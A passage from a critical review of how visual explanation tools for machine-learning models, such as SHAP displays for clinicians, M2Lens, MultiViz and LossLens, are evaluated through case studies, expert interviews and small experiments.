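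The researchers hid the models' performance scores so that participants would rely on medical knowledge. In one task, each participant chose a patient for whom the random forest and the LSTM had made similar errors, compared the features that the two models relied on most, and said which model made more sense. Twelve chose the LSTM, three chose the forest and one chose neither. The forest had the smaller percentage error on the 40 patients in the display (5.86 against 8.02), but on 1,475 patients the LSTM's error was about half the forest's. Most participants had therefore picked the model that did better on the larger set.

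This is the best evidence in these studies that people with little machine-learning experience can learn something useful from attributions. However, all 16 participants judged the same pair of models. The LSTM spread its weight over many features, while the forest gave most of them no weight, and participants often praised models for using "diverse" features. A general preference for models that use more information would have produced the same answers. That preference would have led participants to the wrong model if the simpler one had been better, but the study did not include such a pair.

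Results were weaker on a harder task, in which participants ranked all four models for heart patients aged 66 to 70. The display contained only five patients in that age range. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly in rank. Participants ranked the forest third, although it had the largest error of the four models on 126 patients of those ages.

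Their reasoning also varied. Two participants thought it a strength that a model relied on different hours of the same measure, and two thought it a weakness. In another task, one participant chose the oxygen level in the air given to patients at the sixth hour and saw red and blue dots scattered without a pattern. The participant said this made sense because the value depends on the doctor's experience, but the scatter may only have reflected the sample of 11 patients. An expert with enough medical knowledge can find a reason for almost any picture, and He and colleagues acknowledge that users may settle for plausible explanations over accurate ones. The data scientists who tried Gamut had the same tendency despite their machine-learning training.

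### Normal ranges and patient records

Six participants in the VMS study said that a value in the normal range shouldn't count as important. Doctors are used to judging a measurement against the range expected in healthy people, but the red and blue cells compare it with the average for intensive-care patients. The colors therefore couldn't show them whether a value was normal, since a value above that average may be healthy and an average value may be alarming.

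Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) had built *VBridge* around this habit three years earlier. They worked with six clinicians, averaging 17 years' experience, at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. The models predicted five types of complication after heart surgery from the records of 1,826 children, a quarter of whom had complications. The clinicians' first difficulty was with the features. They understood pulse readings, but not what to make of a high "trend" in pulse, which software had calculated from thousands of readings.

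VBridge still uses SHAP, but it presents each attribution alongside familiar clinical information. It groups features that come from the same measurement, so a clinician can look at "pulse" as a whole and open its mean, variation and trend if needed. An arrow shows whether a value lies above or below the reference range, which the software calculates from similar patients without complications. Lines connect features to the original records they came from, and a button marks the periods of surgery that influenced a feature most. The clinician can also ask what would happen if an abnormal value were moved to the edge of its reference range.

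Cheng and colleagues define the reference range as the 95% confidence interval of the healthy group's mean, which would cause trouble if the software followed it literally. This interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, and it shrinks as the group grows. With 550 healthy infants, as in one of their cases, more than nine in ten of them would probably fall outside it. A medical reference range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people. One patient in the case studies had oxygen, pulse and lactate levels that stayed inside the range throughout surgery, which suggests that the software used a wider range than the paper defines. Still, a doctor will assume that a familiar-looking band means what it does on a laboratory report, so the display can mislead if the calculation differs.

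The two clinicians in the case studies generally read the attributions sensibly. One saw that a long operation contributed most to a prediction of heart complications, and changed its duration to a normal value. The contribution fell but the prediction didn't change, and he correctly inferred that other factors still mattered. The other clinician had expected no complications but changed her mind after examining two blood measures she had overlooked. One was a marker of carbon monoxide that she had never used for this purpose, and she wanted to study it further with her team. That was reasonable, because an attribution shows that the model uses a marker but not that the marker affects the patient.

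All four clinicians who gave feedback on VBridge praised how it grouped features, and one confirmed that reference ranges made contributions easier to understand and accept. But all four had helped design the system. Their success shows that clinicians can learn to read such a display when they help design it, but it remains unclear how newcomers would manage. Senior clinicians tended to study the records and form their own view before looking at the model's prediction, while others started from the prediction and looked for evidence. Cheng and colleagues note that starting from the prediction may encourage people to look only for support, but they did not test whether it led to worse decisions.

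### Explanations in words

The XALIGN participants suggested a written summary next to the display for people without a background in explanation methods. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues propose generating it with a language model but haven't built it. A project in the French breadmaking industry shows some of what could go wrong. In *Explaining Complex ML Models to Domain Experts Using LLM & Visualization* (2025), Twitchell, Katsirelos and colleagues added a chat assistant, based on the since superseded ChatGPT-4, to a display of a Bayesian network, a model drawn as a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on each other. The variables were 27 measurements of dough and bread, such as stickiness and crispiness, and the network came from 287 observations and experts' knowledge of the order of the breadmaking steps.

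The assistant explained the results of statistical tests in prose. In one published example, a test showed that the colour and thickness of bread were still related after accounting for crispiness. The assistant explained this correctly, then warned that adjusting the process to change the colour might also change the thickness. The warning goes beyond what the test showed, because two properties can be related through a shared cause, such as time in the oven, and some ways of changing one would not affect the other. A baker without statistical training couldn't easily tell the result from the speculation.

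The panel was three modellers and one agricultural researcher, whom Twitchell and colleagues describe as a "proxy" for domain experts. Users liked the assistant as a record of the tests they had run, but found its answers much too long. One said, "I kind of can't be bothered to read so many words." The assistant did worse on questions about breadmaking, where a specialist would most want a sound answer. In the last session, the agricultural researcher used the tool with a modeller, so the study did not test how a breadmaking specialist would understand it alone.

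Short explanations written for the reader's own field have done better. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about ordering blood products before surgery, then revised them after seeing a model's advice. They followed the advice more when a clinical explanation accompanied it than when they saw the result alone or with SHAP. The test was controlled, but greater acceptance doesn't show that the clinicians understood the model better, and a clear explanation might also raise acceptance of bad advice.

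People's own ratings have a similar weakness, because people can find a picture easy and still misread it, as the students in Xia and colleagues' study did. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), Haas, Högemann and Thomas showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same predicted risk of heart failure worsening. Most preferred the SHAP chart, which they found intuitive, but they also valued counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the prediction to change. The participants in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), who were members of the public and medical students, tended to favour text over charts, and the format often mattered more than the method behind it. Both studies asked people to rate their own understanding.

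Understanding a display can lower people's opinion of the system it explains. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) asked people questions about biased models of loan decisions, using charts from existing explanation tools. Those who understood the charts better trusted the models less, which is the right result for a biased model. Judging the charts by how much trust they created would have favored the ones people understood least.

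### Simpler models, notes on the chart and training

Xia and colleagues suggest two other remedies, neither of which they tested. A system for a broad audience could use simpler or more familiar analysis models, and any system could include legends, examples and annotations that explain how to interpret the output. The drawback of a simpler model depends on which model it replaces. Replacing t-SNE with a plain chart of two measurements would lose some of the structure in the data. In M2Lens, using a simpler sentiment model would defeat the purpose, because the user wants to know about the specific model being examined.

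Annotations seem easier to try. A note beside a t-SNE map could explain that the gaps between clusters mean little. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* goes further by proposing to combine many runs so that the map itself can show which parts are unstable. This may stop analysts from reading too much into clusters. For XALIGN, one sentence explaining that a large square means frequent use, whatever the effect, would address the most likely misreading. A short test could show whether people would read and remember such notes.

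Training has been tried more often in practice. Even after the tutorial, five of the 16 VMS participants wanted more training, and two of the three XALIGN experts expected to learn more from the display with time. In a hospital that scheduled its nurses with software, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules after one hour of training, according to *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*. The study didn't check whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

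Most of these projects could easily have checked whether experts read the displays correctly. *Testing the Test* (2024) warns that experts may resent anything that resembles an exam, and recommends a relaxed setting and questions from the expert's own field. A test written for heart surgeons can't be reused with meteorologists, but designers of a single system don't need a general test. Five questions such as "Does this large square mean that height strongly affects the prediction?" would have shown whether the meteorology specialist only found XALIGN harder or also misread it.

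## What have experts discovered in case studies?

A case study describes a real user analysing real data with a system. The user notices something odd, follows it through the displays and infers a cause. Someone then has to check that cause another way, because the display that suggested it can't prove it. M2Lens and MultiViz provide the fullest case studies of multimodal models, and they differ most in how they check the cause. Newer models have replaced the three that the experts examined, but readers can still judge the reasoning.

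### Negation in the Multimodal Transformer

One of the language researchers who tried M2Lens examined the Multimodal Transformer (MulT), which relates each modality to each of the others before making a prediction. He looked at 1,869 clips that were not in its training data. In the Summary View, words had the longest bar of the three modalities and voice the shortest. Words also led within the group labelled dominance, where the colours of the predictions matched the colours of the words' influence. At one end of that group, a dense patch of blue showed that words pushed the scores down, and the error there was higher than average.

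To find which words were responsible, he kept the patch selected and sorted the Template View by error. "Pronoun + particle" ranked first, and its row included 21 clips containing "not", which lowered their scores. In the Projection View, "not" appeared near similar words such as "isn't" and "wouldn't", in an area shaded to show large errors. He then opened the clips with the largest errors. In one, the speaker begins with "I really like" and human judges scored the clip as positive, but MulT relied on "not" and gave it a negative score. In other clips, both words of a phrase like "not … bad" lowered the score, although the speakers were mildly positive.

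The expert concluded that MulT couldn't handle double negation. He suggested adding examples of it to the training data or rewriting such phrases in positive form beforehand. But the clips fit two explanations. MulT may treat "not" as a negative word wherever it occurs, or it may handle simple negation and fail only on double negation. The clip that begins "I really like" fits the first explanation better, and adding double negations to the training data might not help with that clip.

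The way he chose the 21 clips also favoured his conclusion, because he had selected clips where words pushed the score down and the errors were large. A clip where "not" correctly lowered the score, as it should in "not worth the money", would have had a small error and probably been left out. So the 21 clips show that "not" can mislead MulT, but not that it usually does. To show that, he would have needed to compare the errors in all the clips containing "not" with the errors in the rest. He could also have checked whether the pattern held in the 4,643 test clips he hadn't looked at.

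Wang and colleagues don't report either comparison or any test of the remedies. The 21 clips make up about 1% of the set, so correcting all of them would raise MulT's accuracy on positive and negative clips by at most about one percentage point.

The same researcher also examined clips where the face dominated the prediction and the errors were small. In these clips, readings of "joy" and "sadness" often occurred together, and both pushed the score up. After watching the videos, he attributed their co-occurrence to intense expressions, which move the facial muscles associated with both emotions. This explanation is mostly about the software that measures faces, so he could have tested it without MulT by checking whether joy and sadness readings rise together in intense expressions throughout the dataset, including clips where the face hardly affected the prediction.

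### Words and pitch in EF-LSTM

The clip about the excellent film comes from the second language researcher's session with EF-LSTM. He was surprised that voice had more influence than words, and that words always had a positive influence even though the dataset had many negative clips. To see which words mattered, he followed the thickest line from words to the group labelled complement and selected the whole group. The Template View listed no word patterns and the Projection View showed no words. When he opened single clips, "fantastic" had no more influence than the words around it, and neither did "excellent" in the film clip.

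He inferred that EF-LSTM had learned nothing about sentiment from text, and thought its simple way of joining the modalities might be to blame. The first inference is well supported. The words did have some influence, since attributions just under 0.1 could add up to almost two points over a 20-word sentence, but if "excellent" gets no higher an attribution than the words around it, the model is not using its meaning. The second inference is a guess, because a poor training run or damaged text data could have produced the same display. Retraining the same design from a different random start would help show whether the fault lay in the design or in that one training run.

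The expert noticed pitch while examining the conflict group, where voice always lowered the score. Pitch was the most common voice pattern in that group, and its attribution was always negative. He then selected the clips with the highest pitch, and in many of them, including the film clip, the speaker sounded cheerful. EF-LSTM seemed to respond at the points where the pitch changed direction, so he thought it had picked up a real signal but given it the wrong sign.

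His counterexamples are convincing for those clips. The claim that pitch is *always* negative is harder to accept, because an attribution depends on what the software substitutes for the missing feature. If a model simply adds up the effects of its features, and the replacement values come from the same clips, a feature's attributions average zero over the dataset and can't all be negative. Pitch may have looked negative everywhere because the software compared it with something else, such as silence.

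His untested remedy, removing pitch, could also make the model less accurate. If high pitch goes with complaints in most of the training clips, pitch may help the model overall even if it leads the model to misjudge a few cheerful speakers. Finding out would require retraining the model without pitch.

### LXMERT's trouble with blue

Liang and colleagues studied the mistakes of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. They fitted a simple model to predict, from LXMERT's internal features, whether it would get a question wrong. They then asked three people to use MultiViz to work out what the five features most strongly associated with errors represented. Two of the five consistently responded to questions about colour, and LXMERT did especially badly on blue. When either the correct answer or LXMERT's answer was "blue", LXMERT was right only 5.5% of the time, and these questions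 accounted for 8.8% of all its errors. In the published examples, it mistook blue for orange and orange for blue.

The 5.5% is lower than an ordinary accuracy score would be because the group includes questions where LXMERT wrongly answered "blue" as well as those where it missed a blue object. If the two mistakes were equally common, LXMERT correctly answered about 10% of the questions about blue objects, which is still very poor.

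Liang and colleagues then read the source code, including the part that prepares images for the network. They were using a popular version of LXMERT distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Image files usually store each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue, in that order (RGB), but the code switched red and blue (BGR) before passing the image to the network. An orange pixel with the values 255, 165 and 0 becomes 0, 165 and 255, which is sky blue. Colours with equal amounts of red and blue, such as white, grey, black and pure green, don't change.

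This is much stronger confirmation than either M2Lens case has, because the bug can be checked without relying on the display, and it explains why LXMERT confused blue with orange in particular. But the account of the debugging doesn't include a rerun with the colours in the right order, which would show how many of the errors the bug caused.

MultiViz also pointed to the wrong part of the system. The bug altered the image before LXMERT received it. MultiViz's highlights showed that LXMERT had connected the right words with the right objects, so Liang and colleagues placed the fault at the prediction stage, where the network turns its internal features into an answer. A heatmap shows which region of an image mattered, but it can look the same whether the colours in that region are right or wrong.

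Their first attempt at a repair was to retrain the last layer of LXMERT on 500 extra questions. They compared several ways of choosing the questions and measured the change on 1,729 test questions that involved blue:

| How they chose the 500 questions | Gain on questions involving blue | Gain on all test questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.4 points | +0.3 |
| Those LXMERT was least sure about | 0.0 | +0.1 |
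| By two features unrelated to colour | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| By the two colour features | +30.5 | +1.2 |

Choosing the questions on which a model has the lowest confidence is a standard method, but it failed here because LXMERT gave its wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison is good evidence that the annotators had identified the right features. It also shows that a repair can partly work before anyone knows the cause of the errors, since the last layer can learn to answer "blue" when the output of the earlier layers indicates orange.

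### Would a cheaper check have found the same things?

A few lines of code would have revealed most of these faults, although some of the code would have needed a suspect to test.

| Finding | Cheaper check | What the check would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Words dominate MulT's predictions | Replace each modality in turn with the same modality from another clip | Which words matter |
| MulT makes large errors on clips with "not" | List the average error for clips containing each common word | The pattern of double negation |
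| EF-LSTM ignores "excellent" | Replace it with "terrible" and rerun the model | Why the model ignores it |
| Pitch lowers EF-LSTM's scores | Draw a partial dependence curve for pitch | That the speakers sounded cheerful |
| LXMERT confuses blue with orange | Count the errors for each pair of correct and given answers | The bug in the code |

The last check would probably have found the LXMERT bug fastest. LXMERT chooses from more than three thousand answers, but blue accounts for so many errors that it would appear near the top of a list sorted by error count. Anyone who has worked with image files might suspect swapped colours on seeing blue and orange change places. MultiViz led to the same suspicion through the internal features, and either way, someone would still have to read the code.

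Counting the training examples that contain a suspicious word can also suggest a cause. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) describes a sentiment model that gave a positive sentence a negative score because it relied on "even", a word strongly associated with negative clips in its training set. The same count for "not" would have given the first M2Lens researcher a likely explanation. But small counts can mislead. The 2025 paper also discusses black clothing, which appears in 13 positive and 8 negative training videos. Tossing a fair coin 21 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

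*Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested a sentiment model built on a large language model and found that it failed on clips where the modalities disagreed. Without the text, the same model got 63 to 87% of those clips right. The dominance of words that the first researcher saw in MulT therefore still affects newer models. Removing the text also showed that this dominance causes mistakes, which the M2Lens chart could not show.

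In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) examined four models without using a visual display. The models predict the survival of patients with glioma, a brain tumour, from microscope slides and gene activity. Across 575 patients, slides contributed about 40% of the variation in each model's predictions, gene activity about 55% and interactions between the two about 4%. The models that ranked patients' survival most accurately showed no more interaction than the others. A small table of such numbers can replace the top of the M2Lens Summary View for showing which modality matters most.

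Some automatic checks can also find faults that nobody suspected. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) describes one called DECAT, which classifies the signal behind a model's predictions as shared across modalities, specific to one modality, spurious or noise. On data from 8,979 cancer patients, it detected that models were using cancer type as a shortcut, which a standard accuracy measure had missed. The test needed neither cancer-type labels nor a prior guess that cancer type was the problem. But DECAT only reports that a signal looks spurious, and an analyst still has to work out where it comes from.

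Looking at individual cases is still useful for that step. A table of errors by word would have put "not" near the top if the errors were common enough, but someone had to read the sentences to notice the double negations. M2Lens made it easy to go from the group to the sentences and videos, which is a smaller advantage than finding the fault.

### Metal in a nerve

The more recent cases come from chemistry and medicine, and one involves multimodal data but no prediction model. Rave, Kronenberg and colleagues (2026), in *MIA*, present a system for chemists who measure the same tissue with several instruments. In one case, the question was whether gadolinium, a metal that doctors inject to improve MRI scans, stays in human nerves. The tissue was a slice of sciatic nerve from an autopsy. An infrared microscope measured 211 channels, which reflect the tissue's molecules, at points 5 micrometres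 apart. A laser-based instrument measured four elements, including gadolinium, at points 15 micrometres apart.

MIA used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place every pixel on a map, then grouped the pixels into clusters. The researchers gave the elements twice the weight so that the 211 infrared channels wouldn't outweigh the four element channels. The gadolinium signal fell mostly in one cluster, which an expert confirmed by inspecting the spectra.

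The instrument measured gadolinium directly, so there is little doubt that the cluster contains it. It is less certain that the metal settles in one kind of tissue. Gadolinium was one of the measurements used to form the clusters, so pixels rich in it would tend to be grouped together wherever they came from. The infrared data alone had already separated the nerve's bundles, their sheaths, the connective tissue and the blood vessels. Comparing the average gadolinium level in each of these would have answered the question without this circularity.

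Rave and colleagues also explain that their collaborators supplied the data and workflow for each case, and that Rave's team then repeated the steps in MIA. The nerve example is therefore closer to a usage scenario, an illustration by the designers, than to a record of an expert making a discovery. XALIGN's designers also created its loan and weather examples.

Another MIA example compares two pigment samples with five known pigments. Rave and colleagues acknowledge that software could choose the best match by itself. The pictures support their modest claim that the display also shows that the match holds across the whole sample, rather than depending on a few odd pixels, and that the two pigments partly resemble each other, as chemists would expect.

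### Symptoms after cancer treatment

In *L-VISP*, Floricel, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a model that predicts how severe nine symptoms will be a year after treatment for head and neck cancer. Its inputs are the earlier symptom ratings and treatment records of 937 patients. In the case study, two data modellers and a cancer specialist, all co-authors, found that the model overestimated symptom severity for the worst-affected patients and underestimated it for the least affected. Prediction models more often err the other way, towards the average.

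This finding about the model is also confirmed, because the display shows the patients' actual ratings next to the predictions. A table of average errors for each patient group would have revealed it too. Floricel and colleagues leave the fix to future work.

Their other discovery is less certain. The display linked swallowing problems to tooth problems, which surprised the team, and the specialist recommended further investigation because tooth pain can have several causes. But the link came from a second model, which the modellers used because its weights are easier to inspect, and the model that makes the predictions may rely on different symptoms. Changing the patients' tooth ratings and rerunning the prediction model would show whether it uses them to predict swallowing problems.

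Publications also differ in how they present such findings. *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis* (2026) treats the patterns in its cases as hypotheses and uses earlier clinical research to explain why they deserve study. In *Visual analytics framework for survival analysis and biomarker discovery*, Kokošar, Turkay and colleagues (2026) instead reproduce published analyses, which gives them known results to compare with. This is a good test of whether the tool calculates correctly and has the components the analysis needs, but it can't show that someone would have found the result without knowing where to look.

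### How often, and compared with what?

The confirmed LXMERT bug shows that inspecting a network's internal features can reveal a real fault. The M2Lens cases show only that an expert can form a specific, testable suspicion in a session of about 50 minutes.

Even a confirmed case doesn't show how often users make such discoveries. The two published M2Lens cases come from two of the three experts. Wang and colleagues don't report how many suspicions the experts followed and then dropped, or how many faults they missed. Designers also choose which cases to publish, and they have little reason to choose a session in which the expert found nothing. A better record would include every insight each user reached, right or wrong. *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools* (2025) describes a planned study of this kind with health professionals, but reports only pilot interviews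 with two emergency doctors so far.

A case study also can't show that a system works better than the alternatives. Rave and colleagues argue that a controlled comparison doesn't suit a tool like MIA that combines many functions, and that their own experts would have been biased because they helped to develop it. This is a fair defence of how they tested whether MIA is useful to its own users. But they also say that MIA supports insights that are difficult to obtain with existing software, and testing that claim requires someone to try the existing software on the same problem.

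A similar test of M2Lens would be easy to arrange. Researchers could give the same 1,869 clips, MulT's scores and a list of average errors by word to a language specialist who has never seen the system, and see whether the specialist notices the problem with "not" within 50 minutes.

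## What can interviews with a few experts establish?

In an expert interview, a person who knows the subject tries a system and then answers questions about it. Designers of visual analytics systems rely heavily on these interviews, often with fewer than ten people. The interviews are good at showing what confuses users and what a system lacks. Many papers also offer them as evidence that a system is useful, but a few interviews are much weaker evidence of that.

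### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. It works well for a sentiment model because people have already scored every clip, but less well for M2Lens, whose users are trying to find out what a model gets wrong and why. Nobody has a complete list of MulT's faults to check their findings against.

People can also do the job in different ways. In Zhang's example, developers who want to compare several models first have to decide how many to compare and on which features. Some will go through the models one at a time, while others will start from the data. If an experimenter lets people choose, differences between their choices may hide the effect of the system, but if the experimenter prescribes a method, people who don't know it may be unable to finish.

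Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* that the result also depends on the user. The researcher who concluded that EF-LSTM misread pitch had played the videos and heard cheerful voices. Another user might have looked at the same display without playing them, so any score for M2Lens would partly reflect the person using it.

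In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that the difficulty arises because people need explanations when they can't fully state what they want from a model. No score can fully measure a goal that hasn't been fully specified. A bank may want its loan model to be fair without being able to list every way it could be unfair. A medical system may be designed to lower patients' cholesterol without accounting for whether they will keep to the treatment. Uncertainty about a missile's position is different, because engineers can quantify it.

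They propose three kinds of evaluation. The last column of this table applies each one to a sentiment model.

| Kind | Who takes part | What they do | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people the system is for | The real task, or a shorter version of it | Developers look for faults, and someone checks which faults are real |
| Human-grounded | Anyone | A simple task that keeps the essence of the real one | People read an explanation and predict the model's score |
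| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software calculates a stand-in for quality | Count the features in an explanation, assuming that short ones are clearer |

Functionally grounded tests are easy to run, but their results are only as reliable as the stand-in they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly where experiments with people have already shown that the stand-in works. Human-grounded tests are easy to recruit for, but they may leave out whatever made the real task hard. Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence and take the most expert time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the software's explanations with ones that people wrote for the same task.

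Expert interviews involve the right people and often a task close to the real one. The experts say whether the system helped, but nobody counts how many faults they found or how many of those were real.

### Three people and one crowded view

The M2Lens interviews followed a common pattern. Wang and colleagues met the three experts separately, and none had used the system before. The team explained the background and the design, then asked each expert to diagnose the MulT and EF-LSTM models. After exploring the system for 50 minutes, the experts commented on the workflow, the displays, possible uses and improvements.

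All three experts approved of M2Lens. They said they usually judged a model by its overall performance figures or by feature attributions for single cases, and that M2Lens added the levels in between. The Summary View was their favourite. One liked the heatmap that shows where errors are large, and another liked the drawn faces and the video playback. Two found the Instance View, which shows single clips, "a little complex", and one wanted bookmarks for saving selections.

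The experts also said they needed about 20 minutes to grasp all the parts of the system. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the 50 minutes included these 20. If so, the experts' opinions are based on about half an hour of fluent use.

Complaints are probably the most reliable part of the interviews. Experts who have just spent an hour with a system's designers have reasons to be polite, but little reason to invent a problem. A complaint is also useful even if only one expert makes it, because the designers can check it themselves, for example by looking at a view the expert found crowded.

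Wang and colleagues' case studies and interviews came out of the same three sessions, so they are one body of evidence, although the paper presents them as two demonstrations that the system works. Two of the three interviewees were the researchers behind the published cases, and someone who has just made a surprising discovery with a tool will probably speak well of it. The one who had studied EF-LSTM cited his own finding about how it handles text as an example of what the system had shown him. Only the third expert, the software engineer, gave an opinion without also having a published case.

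### Five outsiders rate LossLens

A team can avoid some of this overlap by interviewing people who had no part in the case studies. *LossLens* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such interviews about a system that displays loss landscapes, which show how a network's error would change if its parameters had other values. Good sets of parameters lie at the bottom of valleys. The system doesn't deal with multimodal models, but the paper describes its interviews in more detail than most.

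They had developed the system and its case studies with their co-authors, so they recruited five independent researchers. Two of the five studied loss landscapes, and the others worked on deep learning, loss functions or the mathematics of shape. All five attended a single group session of 90 minutes. The team presented the system and demonstrated its two case studies, and the experts then explored the same two cases and filled in a questionnaire. They rated these statements out of 5:

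| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Adding my own cases to LossLens was easy | 4.4 |
| It helped me understand the model's loss landscape | 4.3 |
| It is more efficient and effective than traditional methods | 4.2 |
| It helped me infer hidden properties of the model | 3.4 |
| Its visual designs are easy to understand | 3.1 |

Xie and colleagues report an overall average of 3.88 and describe the feedback as positive. That average obscures the most useful result, a middling 3.1 from five specialists for ease of understanding. The team responded by writing more documentation. The high rating for helpfulness also calls for caution, because people who struggle to read a display may be wrong about what they learned from it.

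The comparison with traditional methods is weaker than its 4.2 rating suggests. The experts didn't do the same task both ways during the session, so they were comparing LossLens with their memory of other tools. The rated statement also combines efficiency and effectiveness, though a system can have one without the other. One expert praised LossLens by describing an imagined debugging session.

The experts had also seen the case studies first, so they already knew what there was to find. Their exploration could show that they were able to follow an analysis, but not that they could have made the discovery themselves. And in a group, people may hear one another's opinions before giving their own, in which case the designers learn less from five ratings than they would from five separate interviews.

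### Ten advisers rate MExplore

*MExplore* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that helps people learn medicine from clinical texts. The system picks out terms such as diseases, symptoms and drugs, and draws documents as bodies in space and their paragraphs as stars. Ten experts, including doctors, medical researchers and two visualisation specialists, helped the team settle on four design requirements over several rounds of discussion.

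Pang and colleagues later interviewed the experts who had helped set the requirements and gave them a questionnaire. They describe it as having 11 items but print only ten. Five of these concern how easy the system is to use and whether the expert would use it. Four ask whether MExplore meets each of the four requirements, and the last asks whether it helps people build a full account of a disease. The experts were very positive. Their answers show that the designers had listened to them, but not that the requirements were the right ones, since the same experts had helped write them.

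A questionnaire's wording can bring out doubts as well as approval, as it did with XALIGN's panel of three. Most items in MExplore's questionnaire are about the system, and none tests whether the experts read a display correctly.

Several experts expected MExplore to help learners remember what they had studied, but the interviews could not show whether it did, so Pang and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They randomly divided 20 second-year medical students into two equal groups. One group used MExplore, and the other could use textbooks, search for cases or consult other sources. Each student wrote an "illness script" for each of three diseases, listing the conditions that make the disease likely, what goes wrong in the body and the consequences. Two weeks later, the students wrote the scripts again from memory.

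The MExplore group scored about 7 percentage points higher at first and about 10 points higher two weeks later, averaged over the three diseases and three parts of the script. Each group had ten students, and Pang and colleagues report no test of how likely such gaps would be by chance. The result is still better evidence of learning than an expert's forecast. The team could score students this way because doctors largely agree on what a correct description of meningitis contains. An equivalent test of M2Lens would need a model whose faults the experimenters already knew.

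### What three, five or ten people can show

Interviews are better at finding problems than at proving success. If a fault in the interface troubles a share p of all potential users, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen users runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Unanimous praise is harder to interpret, because three randomly chosen users would all like a system one time in eight even if only half of all potential users liked it.

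| People interviewed | Chance of meeting a fault that troubles half of users | Chance of meeting a fault that troubles one in ten | Lowest approval rate that fits unanimous praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as for M2Lens | 88% | 27% | 37% |
| 5, as for LossLens | 97% | 41% | 55% |
| 10, as for MExplore | 99.9% | 65% | 74% |

The last column gives the approval rate among potential users at which every expert interviewed would still praise the system one time in twenty. Three experts could therefore all be satisfied with a system that most potential users would dislike. The real uncertainty is larger, because no team chose its experts at random and some experts may have kept their objections to themselves.

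Three interviews will usually turn up the worst problems, so they are a sensible form of formative evaluation, which is testing meant to improve a design, for example by moving a button. They are a poor form of summative evaluation, which is meant to judge whether the finished system is useful and worth adopting. Khayat and colleagues stress that the two kinds of evaluation differ in purpose, not timing.

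Interviewing more experts would help, and so would a better mix of them. Experts who know a system well have usually helped to build it, while outside experts have usually had only about an hour with it. The M2Lens and LossLens experts could be frank but had little time to find out how each system would fit into their work. MExplore's advisers understood its purpose much better but had a stake in its success.

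### What the field usually does

Doshi-Velez and Kim credit the visualisation community with a strong habit of checking that a system does its intended job, but designers seldom check this by experiment. Zhang searched 230 papers from 2007 to 2021 for requirements. About 48% of these papers used case studies in their evaluation, about 32% used interviews and fewer than 7% used experiments. A preliminary look at later papers showed a similar pattern.

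The numbers of participants are small too. Wu and colleagues examined 30 papers from the 2021 conference where M2Lens appeared. In 22 of them, researchers observed people using the system, with an average of 4.7 participants. In five, they only demonstrated the system and asked for opinions. In three, they ran controlled experiments, with an average of 18 participants. Several of the "case studies" were actually usage scenarios. Yet 27 of the 30 papers listed their evaluation among their main contributions.

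Khayat and colleagues asked how well each method can prove that a system is useful. They took 97 papers from a leading visual analytics conference in 2017 and 2018 and dropped those that had no evaluation beyond a usage scenario. The remaining 82 papers contained 182 evaluations, which they sorted into seven categories. They then ranked the categories, with 1 as the best:

| Category | What it involves | Evaluations | Quality of evidence | Feasibility |
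|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical methods | Proving a property, such as running time | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Automation testing | Measuring software without users, such as a model's accuracy | 19 | 2 | 5 |
| User testing | Measuring how well people perform | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Insight-based evaluation | Recording what users discover and turning it into numbers | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Case studies, including interviews | Observing and questioning experts | 67 | 4 | 3 |
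| Inspection | Checking the system against a list of requirements, without users | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| User opinion | Collecting ratings on a questionnaire | 17 | 5 | 2 |

The quality rank combines validity, which is whether a finding is correct, with generalisability, which is whether it holds for people and problems that nobody tested. Khayat and colleagues break each method into steps and treat each step as a chance for something to go wrong. If the risks are independent, the probability that a study avoids all of them is

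SQ = (1 − P(risk₁)) × (1 − P(risk₂)) × … × (1 − P(riskₙ))

If three steps each had a 20% chance of going wrong, the chance of sound evidence would be 51%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so Khayat and colleagues counted the high risks, the normal risks and the steps that reduce risk, such as statistical tests. Where there was no clear winner on these counts, they declared a tie.

The risks they list for case studies are unrepresentative experts and problems, and researchers who miss or misread what an expert says. A more basic risk is that researchers infer a system's usefulness indirectly, from people's accounts of it. Questionnaires rank last because they measure satisfaction, and users may like a system that lacks a function they need. By this ranking, the LossLens experts' comments are better evidence than their ratings, even though the ratings look more scientific.

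Khayat and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is partly subjective. The methods it places highest also can't answer the main question about M2Lens, which is whether anyone learns from its templates. A proof that the software finds the templates quickly would count as the best kind of evidence but wouldn't answer that question. Combining validity and generalisability also hides a difference that matters for interviews, which can be quite accurate about three people but provide little evidence about others.

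Their advice is more useful than the ranks. They recommend that researchers use the best feasible method, explain why if they use a weaker one, and combine several methods so that the weaknesses of one don't determine the result. They criticise the designers of DeepEyes, a tool for designing neural networks, for inspecting it against requirements when they could have measured whether it saved training time or produced more accurate networks.

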